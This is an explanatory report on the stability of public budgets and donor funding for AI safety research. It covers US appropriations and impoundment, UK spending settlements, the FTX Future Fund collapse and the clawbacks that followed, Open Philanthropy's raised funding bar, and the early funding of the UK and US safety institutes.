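# How stable government budgets and philanthropic commitments for AI safety have been

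## How public budgets and philanthropic commitments are made and withdrawn

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their developers did not intend. Researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, study how to train and monitor them, and write standards. AI companies fund much of this work, and most of the rest of the money comes from governments and a small number of rich donors.

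Governments mainly fund their own institutes. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and a testing center in the US Commerce Department that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (the US center). Donors fund nonprofits, university groups and fellowships, often through a grantmaker. The largest grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

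Whether the money to staff a three-year project will still be there in year three depends a lot on how far it has moved through approval and payment, and on who can still stop it.

### A US dollar, from request to payment

The US fiscal year runs from October to September, and Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the steps. The president sends Congress a budget request, due in early February. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have twelve subcommittees, which question officials and draft one bill each. The two chambers then agree on a single text, and the president signs it. The resulting law, called an appropriation, lets an agency commit a stated sum to a stated purpose, normally within that one year. Money leaves the Treasury only later, when the agency pays its staff and contractors.

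More steps follow the signature before the money can be spent. Szakal (2025), in *NIST Budget Update*, charts them for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the Commerce Department set up the US center. NIST drafts a spend plan, the department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before NIST gets its funds.

Congress can reject the cuts a president requests. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $832 million for NIST, down from $1,157 million the year before, but Congress provided $1,847 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). That total included about $663 million for outside projects that members of Congress had chosen, so NIST's laboratory research is a fairer comparison. It received $857 million in 2025 and $844 million in 2026, against a request of $707 million. Congress also kept the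 full $175 million for a program for small manufacturers that the president wanted to end. Congress is responding similarly to the 2027 request for the National Science Foundation. The president requested $3.96 billion, down from $8.75 billion in 2026, but the House committee settled on $7 billion and the Senate's bill has $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts.

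Congress delays funding more often than it refuses it. Since fiscal 1977, it has passed all its regular appropriations bills on time in only four years, most recently for fiscal 1997. When it is late, it usually passes a stopgap, or continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's rate and generally forbids new programs. An established laboratory can manage on that for a few months, but a young institute that was about to double in size has to wait. If the stopgap also fails, the affected agencies must halt most of their work, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. The president signed the 2026 law covering Commerce on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In late March, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spend plan. For fiscal 2027, Congress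 acted a month early but passed only another stopgap, which would run to 11 December 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

An agency's leaders can also redirect money. Congress tends to appropriate lump sums and put more detailed instructions in committee reports. Agencies usually follow these instructions but are not bound by them unless the law incorporates the text. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger US center, estimates that roughly 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible. This flexibility can help AI work as well as hurt it. For 2025, NIST planned to find $10 million for AI within a research total that had not grown.

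The administration can also cut an agency's staff without cutting its budget. By May 2025 NIST had lost about 420 employees through buyouts, early retirement and cuts among probationary staff, even though its research appropriation that year was flat.

In principle, the executive branch cannot simply decline to spend what Congress has appropriated. A 1974 law, the Impoundment Control Act, lets the president withhold funds for up to 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel them. Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) counts the cancellations that Congress passed in July 2025 as the first success for a president under the act since 1992. But a president can do without Congress's agreement by sending the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up, which budget lawyers call a pocket rescission.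 The administration used one on more than $4 billion of foreign aid in 2025, and on 25 September 2026 it announced another, for $810 million in health, education and other programs.

The White House argues that the 1974 law allows this by not expressly forbidding it, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Lawyers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, disagree. They conclude in GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* that the president must release the money unless Congress passes a law to cancel it. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation go ahead in an interim order without deciding whether it was legal. Until the Court decides, an appropriation is less secure than it looked a few years ago, and an agency that spends slowly risks losing whatever it has not committed by the last weeks of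 the fiscal year.

### What a statute protects

Congress separates the law that establishes a body from the law that pays for it. An authorization creates the body or program, gives it duties and may set a ceiling on its funding, but provides no money. Congress can then fund it in full, in part or not at all (Saturno, 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the US center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, compared with the "up to $10 million" that Congress appropriated for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, the center would receive none of the increase until Congress appropriated the money.

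A body established by statute is harder to abolish than one that rests only on an executive order, a president's written instruction to the agencies. The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers of Congress, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's consent or enough votes to override a veto.

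An executive order is also a weak basis for funding. House rules require an authorization in law before an appropriation, and an executive order does not count as one unless it derives from a statute. Any member can object to an appropriation that lacks authorization, and if the chair agrees, the money is removed from the bill. The House can waive the rule, however, and a unit inside an established agency can often rely on the agency's general authority. That makes the unit legal to fund, but the department's secretary has no obligation to keep it and can rename it or give it other work. A statute protects a body's existence and mission much more than its budget, because statutory duties stay in force even in a year when Congress provides too little money to carry them out.

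### A UK settlement

British departments work on a longer budget cycle, and fewer people can change their budgets. In a spending review, the Treasury negotiates with each department and then sets the most it may spend in each of several years, known as its settlement. The government has committed to a multi-year review every two years, according to its guide, *The government's planning and performance framework*. The June 2025 review was the first multi-year settlement from a Labour government since the 2000s, as the Institute for Government's *Spending review 2025* notes. The review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a Commons majority routinely wins that vote.

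No law holds a later government to the figures set in a spending review. Multi-year reviews began in 1998, when Gordon Brown was chancellor, and are a custom rather than a constitutional requirement. The Hansard Society's *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review* describes the limits as "not carved in stone", and a new government is more or less expected to reopen them. Shortly before the 2024 election, the Institute for Government's *When to run the next spending review* (2024) recommended a full review by autumn 2025 that would revisit existing policy and set budgets for the rest of the parliament.

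The Fraser of Allander Institute's *Why do we have a spending review* shows that spending grew faster than planned in every period except the austerity years, when cuts went deeper than planned. It grew more than three times as fast as planned after the 2015 review and twice as fast after the 2021 review. These figures are cash totals for all departments, and high inflation accounts for part of the later overshoot. A small unit can lose funding while its department's budget grows, because ministers divide the settlement among their own programs. An institute in London can see its likely budget further ahead than one in Washington, but it has less protection if ministers turn against it, because they don't need approval from a separate legislature to cut its funding.

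### A philanthropic dollar

Public and private funding seldom mix. A US bill, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation through which philanthropies could support bodies such as the US center. Even the Institute for Progress, which favors the bill, expects appropriations to pay for the core work.

Donations come from a donor's assets, which for the big AI safety donors have usually been cryptocurrency or shares in a technology company. If the price of those assets collapses before the donor gives the money, there is less to give, whatever the donor intended. This is a wealth shock, and the field had a severe one when the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022.

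Next the donor moves the asset, or the cash from selling it, into a charitable vehicle. A private foundation is a separate legal entity, often with the donor on its board. US tax law requires it to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets a year, so its giving cannot easily fall to zero. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership, the charity normally follows the donor's advice about grants, and federal law sets no minimum payout for the account. Money in either vehicle can no longer go back to the donor, but it can still go to charitable causes other than AI safety.

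To make a grant, staff investigate an applicant and recommend a sum, the board or the donor approves it, the two sides sign an agreement, and the funder pays in installments, often yearly and often after a satisfactory progress report. Some grantmakers recommend grants that another organization funds. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. At any of these stages, a funder with as much money as before can change its priorities and decide to fund other work. If a donor goes bankrupt, the bankruptcy estate may try to recover money the recipient has already received, a process known as clawback.

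People use the word "commitment" for promises of very different strength:

- **A public pledge** binds the donor's reputation and usually little else. The Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, describes itself as a moral commitment and not a contract. Courts do sometimes enforce a specific promise to a specific charity that relied on it, but a statement that someone will spend a billion dollars on AI safety names no one who could sue.
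- **A board-approved grant** is firmer, above all once both sides have signed. Before that the board can change its mind. Afterwards the recipient has a claim to the remaining installments, as far as the agreement's conditions and termination clause allow. No claim extends to a renewal, and an organization that lives on two-year grants faces the whole question again every two years.
- **An endowment** is money that the recipient already owns and invests, spending perhaps 4% of its value a year. The donor cannot take it back after a change of heart. Markets can still shrink it, and it is expensive: at 4%, an income of $1 million a year takes $25 million up front.

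### Four kinds of instability and three measures

An institute's mission, staff and published output can change even when its funding is stable. A minister may change a public body's mission without changing its budget, and a foundation may do the same to a grantee at renewal. Leaders and staff can leave while the appropriation stays flat, as happened at NIST in 2025. A body may also keep testing models but stop releasing the results. Budget figures show only changes in funding, so a stable budget is weak evidence that an institute is still doing the job it was founded to do.

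Three measures of funding stability are useful. The largest yearly fall is the biggest drop from one year to the next, as a share of the earlier year's funding. The drawdown is the fall from the highest year to the next low, as a share of the high. The length of notice is the time between when recipients learn of a cut and when it takes effect.

Suppose a funder pays out $10 million, $16 million, $20 million, $15 million, $12 million and $18 million in six successive years. The largest yearly fall is 25%, from $20 million to $15 million. The drawdown is larger, at 40%, because the decline continued for a second year, to $12 million. If the funder told its grantees on 1 October of the third year that payments would shrink from 1 January, they had three months' notice, which is enough time to at least finish some projects and look for other funders. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities'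 *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* points out that the notice for the pocket rescission of September 2026 was five days, but also argues that the administration had been quietly withholding the money for months.

All three measures are unreliable if the series mixes announcements with disbursements, the sums that funders have paid. Suppose a foundation announces a $45 million grant and pays it in three yearly installments of $15 million. Its giving falls from $45 million to zero after the first year if counted by announcement, a drawdown of 100%, but stays at $15 million in all three years if counted by disbursement. Many grant databases list the full sum under the year of the award, while a government's accounts show what it spent each year, so comparing the two directly will make donors look more erratic than they are.

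## 2021–2022: Growth on crypto and technology wealth, and the FTX collapse

Open Philanthropy, later renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest grantmaker in AI safety in 2021. It recommended over $400 million in grants that year, according to *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, a review by its two chief executives, Karnofsky and Berger. Only a minority of this was for AI. Open Philanthropy allocated $300 million to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. AI safety was part of a smaller portfolio for "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future. The portfolio also funded pandemic preparedness and support for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Through 2022, longtermist work received about 30% of everything Open Philanthropy had given, according to Berger's *Our Progress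 in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

Nearly all of that money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose wealth depended heavily on the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Newer donors had made their money in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, paid for a fellowship program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its first awards went to eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, and the PhD awards ran for five years (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). The biggest new donor by far was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

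Funders expected rapid growth. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its grants in 2022 and to triple them by 2025.

### The Future Fund, from launch to resignation

Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in late February 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it with three others. *Announcing the Future Fund* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) states that the team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. The fund wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it listed the safe development of AI among its interests.

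The fund gave money away quickly, in three ways. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff screened the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and typically decided within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. Staff chose another 25 projects themselves, which received more than half of the money.

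By mid-June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. That was about a third of what Open Philanthropy had recommended for all causes in all of 2021, and the fund had awarded it in under four months. AI accounted for 76 of the awards but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Regrantors had picked 60 of those 76, at an average of less than $200,000 each, so many of the AI recipients were probably individuals and small groups with few reserves. The 15% may understate the fund's importance to AI safety, because the fund had also put $34 million into effective altruism, and some effective altruism organizations steer people toward AI safety careers.

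The fund expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon, so its total by the autumn was probably close to $160 million. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a later figure of $30 million for AI safety, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems acting in line with human interests.

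The fund never had an endowment to match these plans. FTX Future Fund (2022) named Bankman-Fried as the foundation's main donor and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as other major contributors. All four made their fortunes from FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research.

FTX ran into serious trouble in early November 2022, and on 10 November the Future Fund's whole team resigned. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that they expected there would be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

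The $1 billion was only ever a possibility, and neither applicants nor grantees hoping for a renewal had any claim to it. A grantee with a signed agreement but no payment could perhaps join the unsecured creditors, who have no particular asset to seize if the debtor fails to pay. In November 2022 it was unclear whether those creditors would receive anything. The court approved a repayment plan worth about $16 billion nearly two years later, going by the dates in *FTX's Billion-Dollar Lawsuits Linger As Creditors Regain Cash* (Wittenberg, 2025). Even a successful claim would have been paid too late to cover a small research group's payroll.

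American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), relaying a Reuters report, describes some grantees who still did not have the money FTX had promised and others who were trying to repay their grants before a court ordered them to. It is hard to say how many people were in each position because the fund's published totals did not separate payments from promises.

### How clawbacks reached grantees who had done nothing wrong

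Clawbacks are meant to be fair to a failed company's creditors. The bankruptcy estate, the legal body that takes over the company's assets, divides whatever it recovers among them. Within days of the filing, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the process in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The estate had two main ways to claw back money.

One was a preference claim, which covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, here from about 11 August 2022. The rule exists so that a company expecting bankruptcy can't pay its favorite creditors first. The counsel expected the estate to ask anyone paid in that period to return some or all of the money, although other lawyers thought such claims were very unlikely to succeed against grantees.

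The other route, a fraudulent conveyance claim, covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. Despite the name, the recipient need not have taken part in any fraud. One version requires no fraudulent intent by anyone, only that the payer was insolvent at the time and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. Most charitable grants from an insolvent donor fit that description. A safety researcher who uses a grant to study language models may do a lot of good, but gives the donor nothing that creditors can sell. Some people argued that FTX had bought a better reputation with its gifts, and that this counted as value. Others replied that reputation puts no money back into the estate.

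Good faith alone was therefore a weak defense, because a recipient generally also had to show that it had given value for the money. Innocent grantees could usually show only good faith.

The FTX Foundation was not among the bankrupt companies, which complicated any attempt to recover grant money. If the money had passed through the foundation, the estate would have to pursue the grantee as a later recipient of FTX's money, or persuade the court to treat the foundation and the companies as one. The law allows both, but in late 2022 nobody could be sure how the court would rule.

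The estate's lawyers began a claim by sending the grantee a letter asking for the money. The grantee could pay, negotiate or refuse. If it refused, the estate had to decide whether a lawsuit was worth the cost. FTX also set up a process for returning money voluntarily. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* advised grantees to get a written release of claims in exchange, since otherwise they might face a second demand for the same money.

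The estate had until November 2024 to sue in the United States, and it appears not to have sought an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Grantees it had not sued by then were probably safe, unless they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Those in other countries could face longer limits, and one in New Zealand expected to wait six years for complete certainty. For two years, a cautious American grantee therefore had reason to hold back cash it would otherwise have spent on research, even if the estate never wrote to it.

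### What the estate recovered

The largest documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism organizations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. They paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023). The American charity paid $22.5 million of this, according to *Habryka's Quick takes*. The charities kept about a tenth of their FTX money, which dated from 2018 and 2019, outside the two-year window. A law firm they hired found no evidence that anyone at either charity had known of the fraud.

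The best-documented lawsuit was against two related nonprofits in Berkeley, California: the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a conference venue and online forums where AI safety researchers meet and publish. FTX's bankruptcy estate sued both on 13 May 2024, alleging fraudulent transfers, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The estate sought about $4.9 million that the center had received between March and October 2022, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. It also sought the return of a $1 million deposit on the venue, a former hotel, which it described as an unpaid loan. The estate complained that the center had ignored its letters for months.

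By the time FTX failed, Lightcone had spent the grant or committed it in contracts, largely to renovate the hotel. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year. Lightcone asked its two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy declined to give any for that purpose.

Less is publicly known about the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, and that in October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena to learn more about the payments. A subpoena would require the center to provide information, but not to repay the money. The sum was large for the field, at more than a fifth of the $30 million that the Future Fund had set aside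 for AI safety.

The court also appointed an independent examiner, who reported in 2024. According to a passage reproduced in *FTX Examiner Report*, by Molly, the Open Philanthropy lawyer who wrote the 2022 explanation of clawbacks, FTX's companies had made over 1,200 charitable donations to causes of all kinds. Without going to court, the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, a total that probably includes the money from Effective Ventures. Its lawyers had started with the largest donations and worked down, and had concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing. The cutoff was unclear, because many people with grants under $50,000 had also received letters.

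Clawbacks directly affected a small share of recipients, mostly those with large grants. Many more people faced the threat of a clawback, which was serious for a solo researcher living on a $40,000 grant even if the estate's lawyers never followed up.

FTX's largest outlay on AI was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, then a young AI company with a stated focus on safety. The investment was more than 16 times what the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety grants, but the fund's grantees had no special right to the shares. Once FTX was bankrupt, its holdings had to be used to repay customers and other creditors, so the proceeds from the stake went to them rather than to safety research.

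### The fall in Meta shares and the higher funding bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its available assets fell by roughly half in 2022. Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2023 that much of the loss, though by no means all, came from the fall in Meta's share price. Moskovitz had been selling Meta shares gradually to spread the risk, and continued to do so. By early 2024, the assets had recovered about half of the loss, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

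Open Philanthropy's grants rose anyway, from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022 and over $750 million in 2023. The 2022 total was about $150 million short of the plan to double, and a smaller allocation to GiveWell's charities can account for nearly all of that gap. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give them $500 million but settled on $350 million. Its longtermist grants grew in 2022. It also gave up its goal of tripling grants by 2025.

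A donor who spends a small part of a fortune each year can keep spending through a crash, at least for a while. By Open Philanthropy's rules of thumb, a funder whose investments earn 5% a year after inflation can spend slightly less than 5% of its starting capital each year forever, but one that spends 8% runs out of money in about 20 years. If a funder spends 4% a year and its assets halve, the same grants cost 8% of what is left, so a fund that would have lasted indefinitely will last about 20 years. No grantee has to lose funding that year, but the funder has to be more selective if it wants its money to last.

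Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) cited both the fall in assets and the likely rush of FTX grantees seeking new funding as reasons to raise the bar for grants. Open Philanthropy would still honor its existing commitments, fund some urgent work and prevent damaging disruption at its core grantees. Karnofsky hoped to have more clarity in about a month.

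The pause ended around the turn of the year, after six or seven weeks. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how staff set the new funding bar. They ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with a number from FTX-linked funders, by asking which of any two grants they would keep if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers, added up the cost of each, and compared the totals with what the available capital could support over the next 20 to 50 years. They chose to fund the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and said it relied heavily on intuition.

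About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending from those 18 months would have passed the new bar outright, and about 70% if all of the fifth tier counted. Karnofsky's best guess was 55%. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now needed funding. An organization could therefore lose its grant even if the funder's budget had not shrunk. Karnofsky expected more discontinued grants than usual, and said that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give grantees time to plan.

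Grantees had trouble judging their own chances because the bar was a comparison with specific past grants, and Open Philanthropy had not published the ranking. In the comments on the post, several leaders of grantee organizations asked to see their own tiers, and some were happy for them to be public. Others objected that a public ranking would damage relationships and that readers would treat a judgment about one grant as a verdict on a whole organization.

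### Replacing the lost grants

Open Philanthropy opened a program for grantees affected by FTX's collapse, but its annual reviews give no total for the program. It did not promise to take over the Future Fund's portfolio, and applicants had to work in one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas and compete with other candidates for funding. In the comments on Karnofsky's announcement, one reader argued that Open Philanthropy should temporarily spend much more, because the affected projects had already passed one funder's checks and started work, and because future founders would notice whether anyone rescued them. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had probably set a lower bar because it had so much money, so its approval was weak evidence that a project deserved more funding. He suggested three months of exit funding for people whose projects would have to close.

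At least one well-known group got new money very quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a two-year grant of $1.25 million to that organization in November 2022, the month of the collapse. The grant was the same size as FTX's. It was listed as general support and not described as a replacement, though the size and timing suggest that it was one. Open Philanthropy already knew the center, having funded it that March. A newcomer whose only backer had been an FTX regrantor had no such relationship and more reason to worry about the pause.

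Karnofsky had told many potential grantees to expect a wait of about a month, with a decision likely within three. Lightcone's finances took most of a year to recover, and replacing the lost funding across the field took longer still. The Future Fund had been giving away well over $100 million a year across its causes. Open Philanthropy, the funder with the most money, did not fill that gap within a year, though other donors may have filled some of it. Open Philanthropy said that its grants for global catastrophic risks, the new name for its longtermist portfolio, had not increased much in 2023. It spent that year mostly on hiring people who could make more grants later, and planned to roughly double the portfolio over the next few years if it found enough good projects.

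### Fraud, insolvency and concentration

The FTX Future Fund was an unstable base for research, and people often cite it as proof that philanthropy in general is too. The fund went from awarding about $132 million in under four months to awarding nothing, with about a day's notice. Grantees who had to repay money they had already spent lost more than their future funding. But this was one fund with an unusual donor, and how much it shows about other philanthropy depends on which parts of the collapse could happen again without a crime.

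If prosecutors were right that Bankman-Fried had been using customers' deposits to cover Alameda's losses, some of the wealth behind the Future Fund was never his to give, and donors could afford less than the boom of early 2022 suggested. Trial testimony identified four people who knew about the fraud, Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang and Singh, who were also the four donors the foundation had named at its launch. Having more than one donor gives little protection if their money comes from the same company. Fraud had ruined foundations before, most famously when Bernard Madoff's investment scheme collapsed in 2008.

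Grantees would have been open to much the same clawback claims even if FTX had been an honest exchange that made bad bets, became insolvent and kept giving. For a recipient, where the money sits matters more than the donor's character. An independent endowment that a solvent donor funded years ago is much safer than grants that depend on a company staying in business. Part of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth was already in foundations by 2022, which helps explain why Open Philanthropy could promise that November to honor its commitments.

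The damage spread because two donor groups supplied much of the field's money. One group's wealth came from crypto and the other's largely from technology shares, and both kinds of asset fell in 2022. When the Future Fund collapsed, the other group was the natural replacement, but it had just lost about half of its assets and would soon reject some of the work it used to fund. A third large donor with wealth in a different kind of asset, such as property, would have helped a great deal.

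Open Philanthropy's experience counts against the broader claim. After a fall in wealth of about 50%, which involved no fraud, it recommended more grant money in each of the next two years, though these figures are not payments. Even so, a large donor with reserves and a long time horizon kept its total giving steady through a market crash that might have forced a smaller donor, or one with a shorter time horizon, to stop. The outlook was worse for individual grantees, since nearly half of the longtermist money that Open Philanthropy had given out in the previous 18 months would not have met its new bar for funding.

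The collapse also left AI safety more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Their wealth had survived the crash, but their priorities could still change, and in 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several kinds of work that it could still easily afford.

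## 2023–2024: New state institutes, and a narrowing by the largest donor

In April 2023, five months after FTX went bankrupt, the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. At the exchange rate of the time, that was about four times what the FTX Future Fund had set aside for AI safety. Safety was only part of the taskforce's purpose. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT) and on buying such systems for public services. They wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities and businesses to adopt the technology widely. The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary.

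By the autumn the taskforce was becoming a safety body. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its work on the risks of the most advanced models, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). It was still responsible for finding uses for AI in the public sector, and the technology department's most senior civil servant was accountable for its spending. On 2 November, the last day of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over its safety research and model testing, and the department kept the rest of the taskforce's work.

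This change of mission favored safety. Ministers made it in seven months without a new law, and a later minister could have reversed it just as easily. None of the announcements divides the £100 million between safety and the taskforce's other work, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on what Britain had put into safety by then.

### The promise to the end of the decade

The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the new body was on a "permanent footing" and reported Sunak's commitment to invest for the rest of the decade. The policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) specified that the government would continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds."

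The paper does not give the 2024–25 figure, so an outsider could not have checked whether a later government had kept the promise. Ministers could also have used the condition to avoid keeping it, since they would judge whether the institute still needed the money. The promise was not adjusted for inflation, which at 3% a year would cut what a flat sum buys by about 14% over five years.

Others soon described the promise as firmer than it was. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison of the new institutes from the Centre for Future Generations, lists the UK as having £100 million "secured until 2030." But the £100 million was the taskforce's start-up money. The government had promised a different annual sum until 2030, without stating the amount and with a condition attached. Still, no other government had made its institute such a long commitment, and a researcher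 deciding whether to leave a company for a government job could reasonably give the promise some weight.

The institute also got priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of publicly funded supercomputers. This mattered because testing advanced models takes a lot of computing power. By May 2024 the technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

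### What Labour dropped and what it kept

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, soon shelved £1.3 billion of technology projects that the Conservatives had announced. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* breaks this down into £800 million for an exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh University, which would have been 50 times faster than any machine then in the country, and £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource. Both promises were less than a year old. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer.

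Kyle's department said that the previous government had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget. In November, Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education, *Kyle*, 2024). The Conservatives answered that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. If so, Labour had more choice than it admitted, although one year's underspend would not have paid for an £800 million machine.

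The government kept the earlier £300 million for the AI Research Resource, which was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. That same summer, it dropped the part of the program that had no budget behind it. Both parts belonged to the same program, so the program's purpose can't explain the difference. The cut did not affect the institute's own budget, but it reduced the future supply of computers that the institute expected to share.

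Labour kept the institute. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a statement on 26 July, Kyle (2024) announced legislation that would put it on a statutory footing with "a permanent remit," which the Conservatives had not offered. A junior minister repeated the intention in October (Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In November, according to Tech Monitor, Kyle added that the bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, funded by the government but running its own affairs.

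The institute may have fared so much better than the supercomputer because it already had staff and a budget for the current year. Its work also suited Labour, whose manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers would need people who could test those models. It also cost little compared with the supercomputer's £800 million. Any one of these might have been enough. The end-of-decade promise probably did less to protect it, because Labour had just shown that it gave little weight to inherited promises with no money behind them.

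By its first anniversary in November 2024, the institute had evaluated 16 models, according to its director and chief technology officer (Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*). Labour had not yet introduced a bill for the planned legislation, which Ilott and Leung called "a critical step" toward the power and independence the institute needed.

### A US center on borrowed money and borrowed staff

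The US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, began with much less. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST a long list of tasks. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would lead a new institute to test models and help develop standards. No statute established it, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes it as existing "on a temporary basis."

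The U.S. AI Safety Institute had no appropriation either until March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. The 2024 spending bill gave NIST "up to $10 million" to establish the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had written to the Appropriations Committee to ask for the money, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

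Because the wording was "up to" $10 million, NIST could lawfully have spent less on the institute. Congress also did not enlarge NIST's research budget to make room for the new work. NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary shows research and development funding falling from $890.5 million in 2023 to $857.2 million in 2024, so the institute's money had to come out of a smaller total. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress in May that the agency had frozen hiring that year and let go students and postdocs working on standards in other fields (Axios (2024)).

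Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, writes in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that Congress never authorized or funded the institute, and that the team lived on "couch change" from elsewhere in the Commerce budget. He is right that Congress never authorized it, but the rest is too strong, given the $10 million in the 2024 spending bill. His description does convey what it is like to run an organization on money that a department finds for it.

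Reich said one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. He was on loan from Stanford, and US law allows an outside institution, often a university or a foundation, to pay the salary of someone who works full-time for the government. Reich was on sabbatical, and his reasons for leaving in January 2025 included uncertainty about the institute's future and other projects he wanted to finish before going back to teaching. Staff loans bring in senior people quickly, without waiting for an appropriation, but they end when the lender or the person wants them to and don't create a permanent post.

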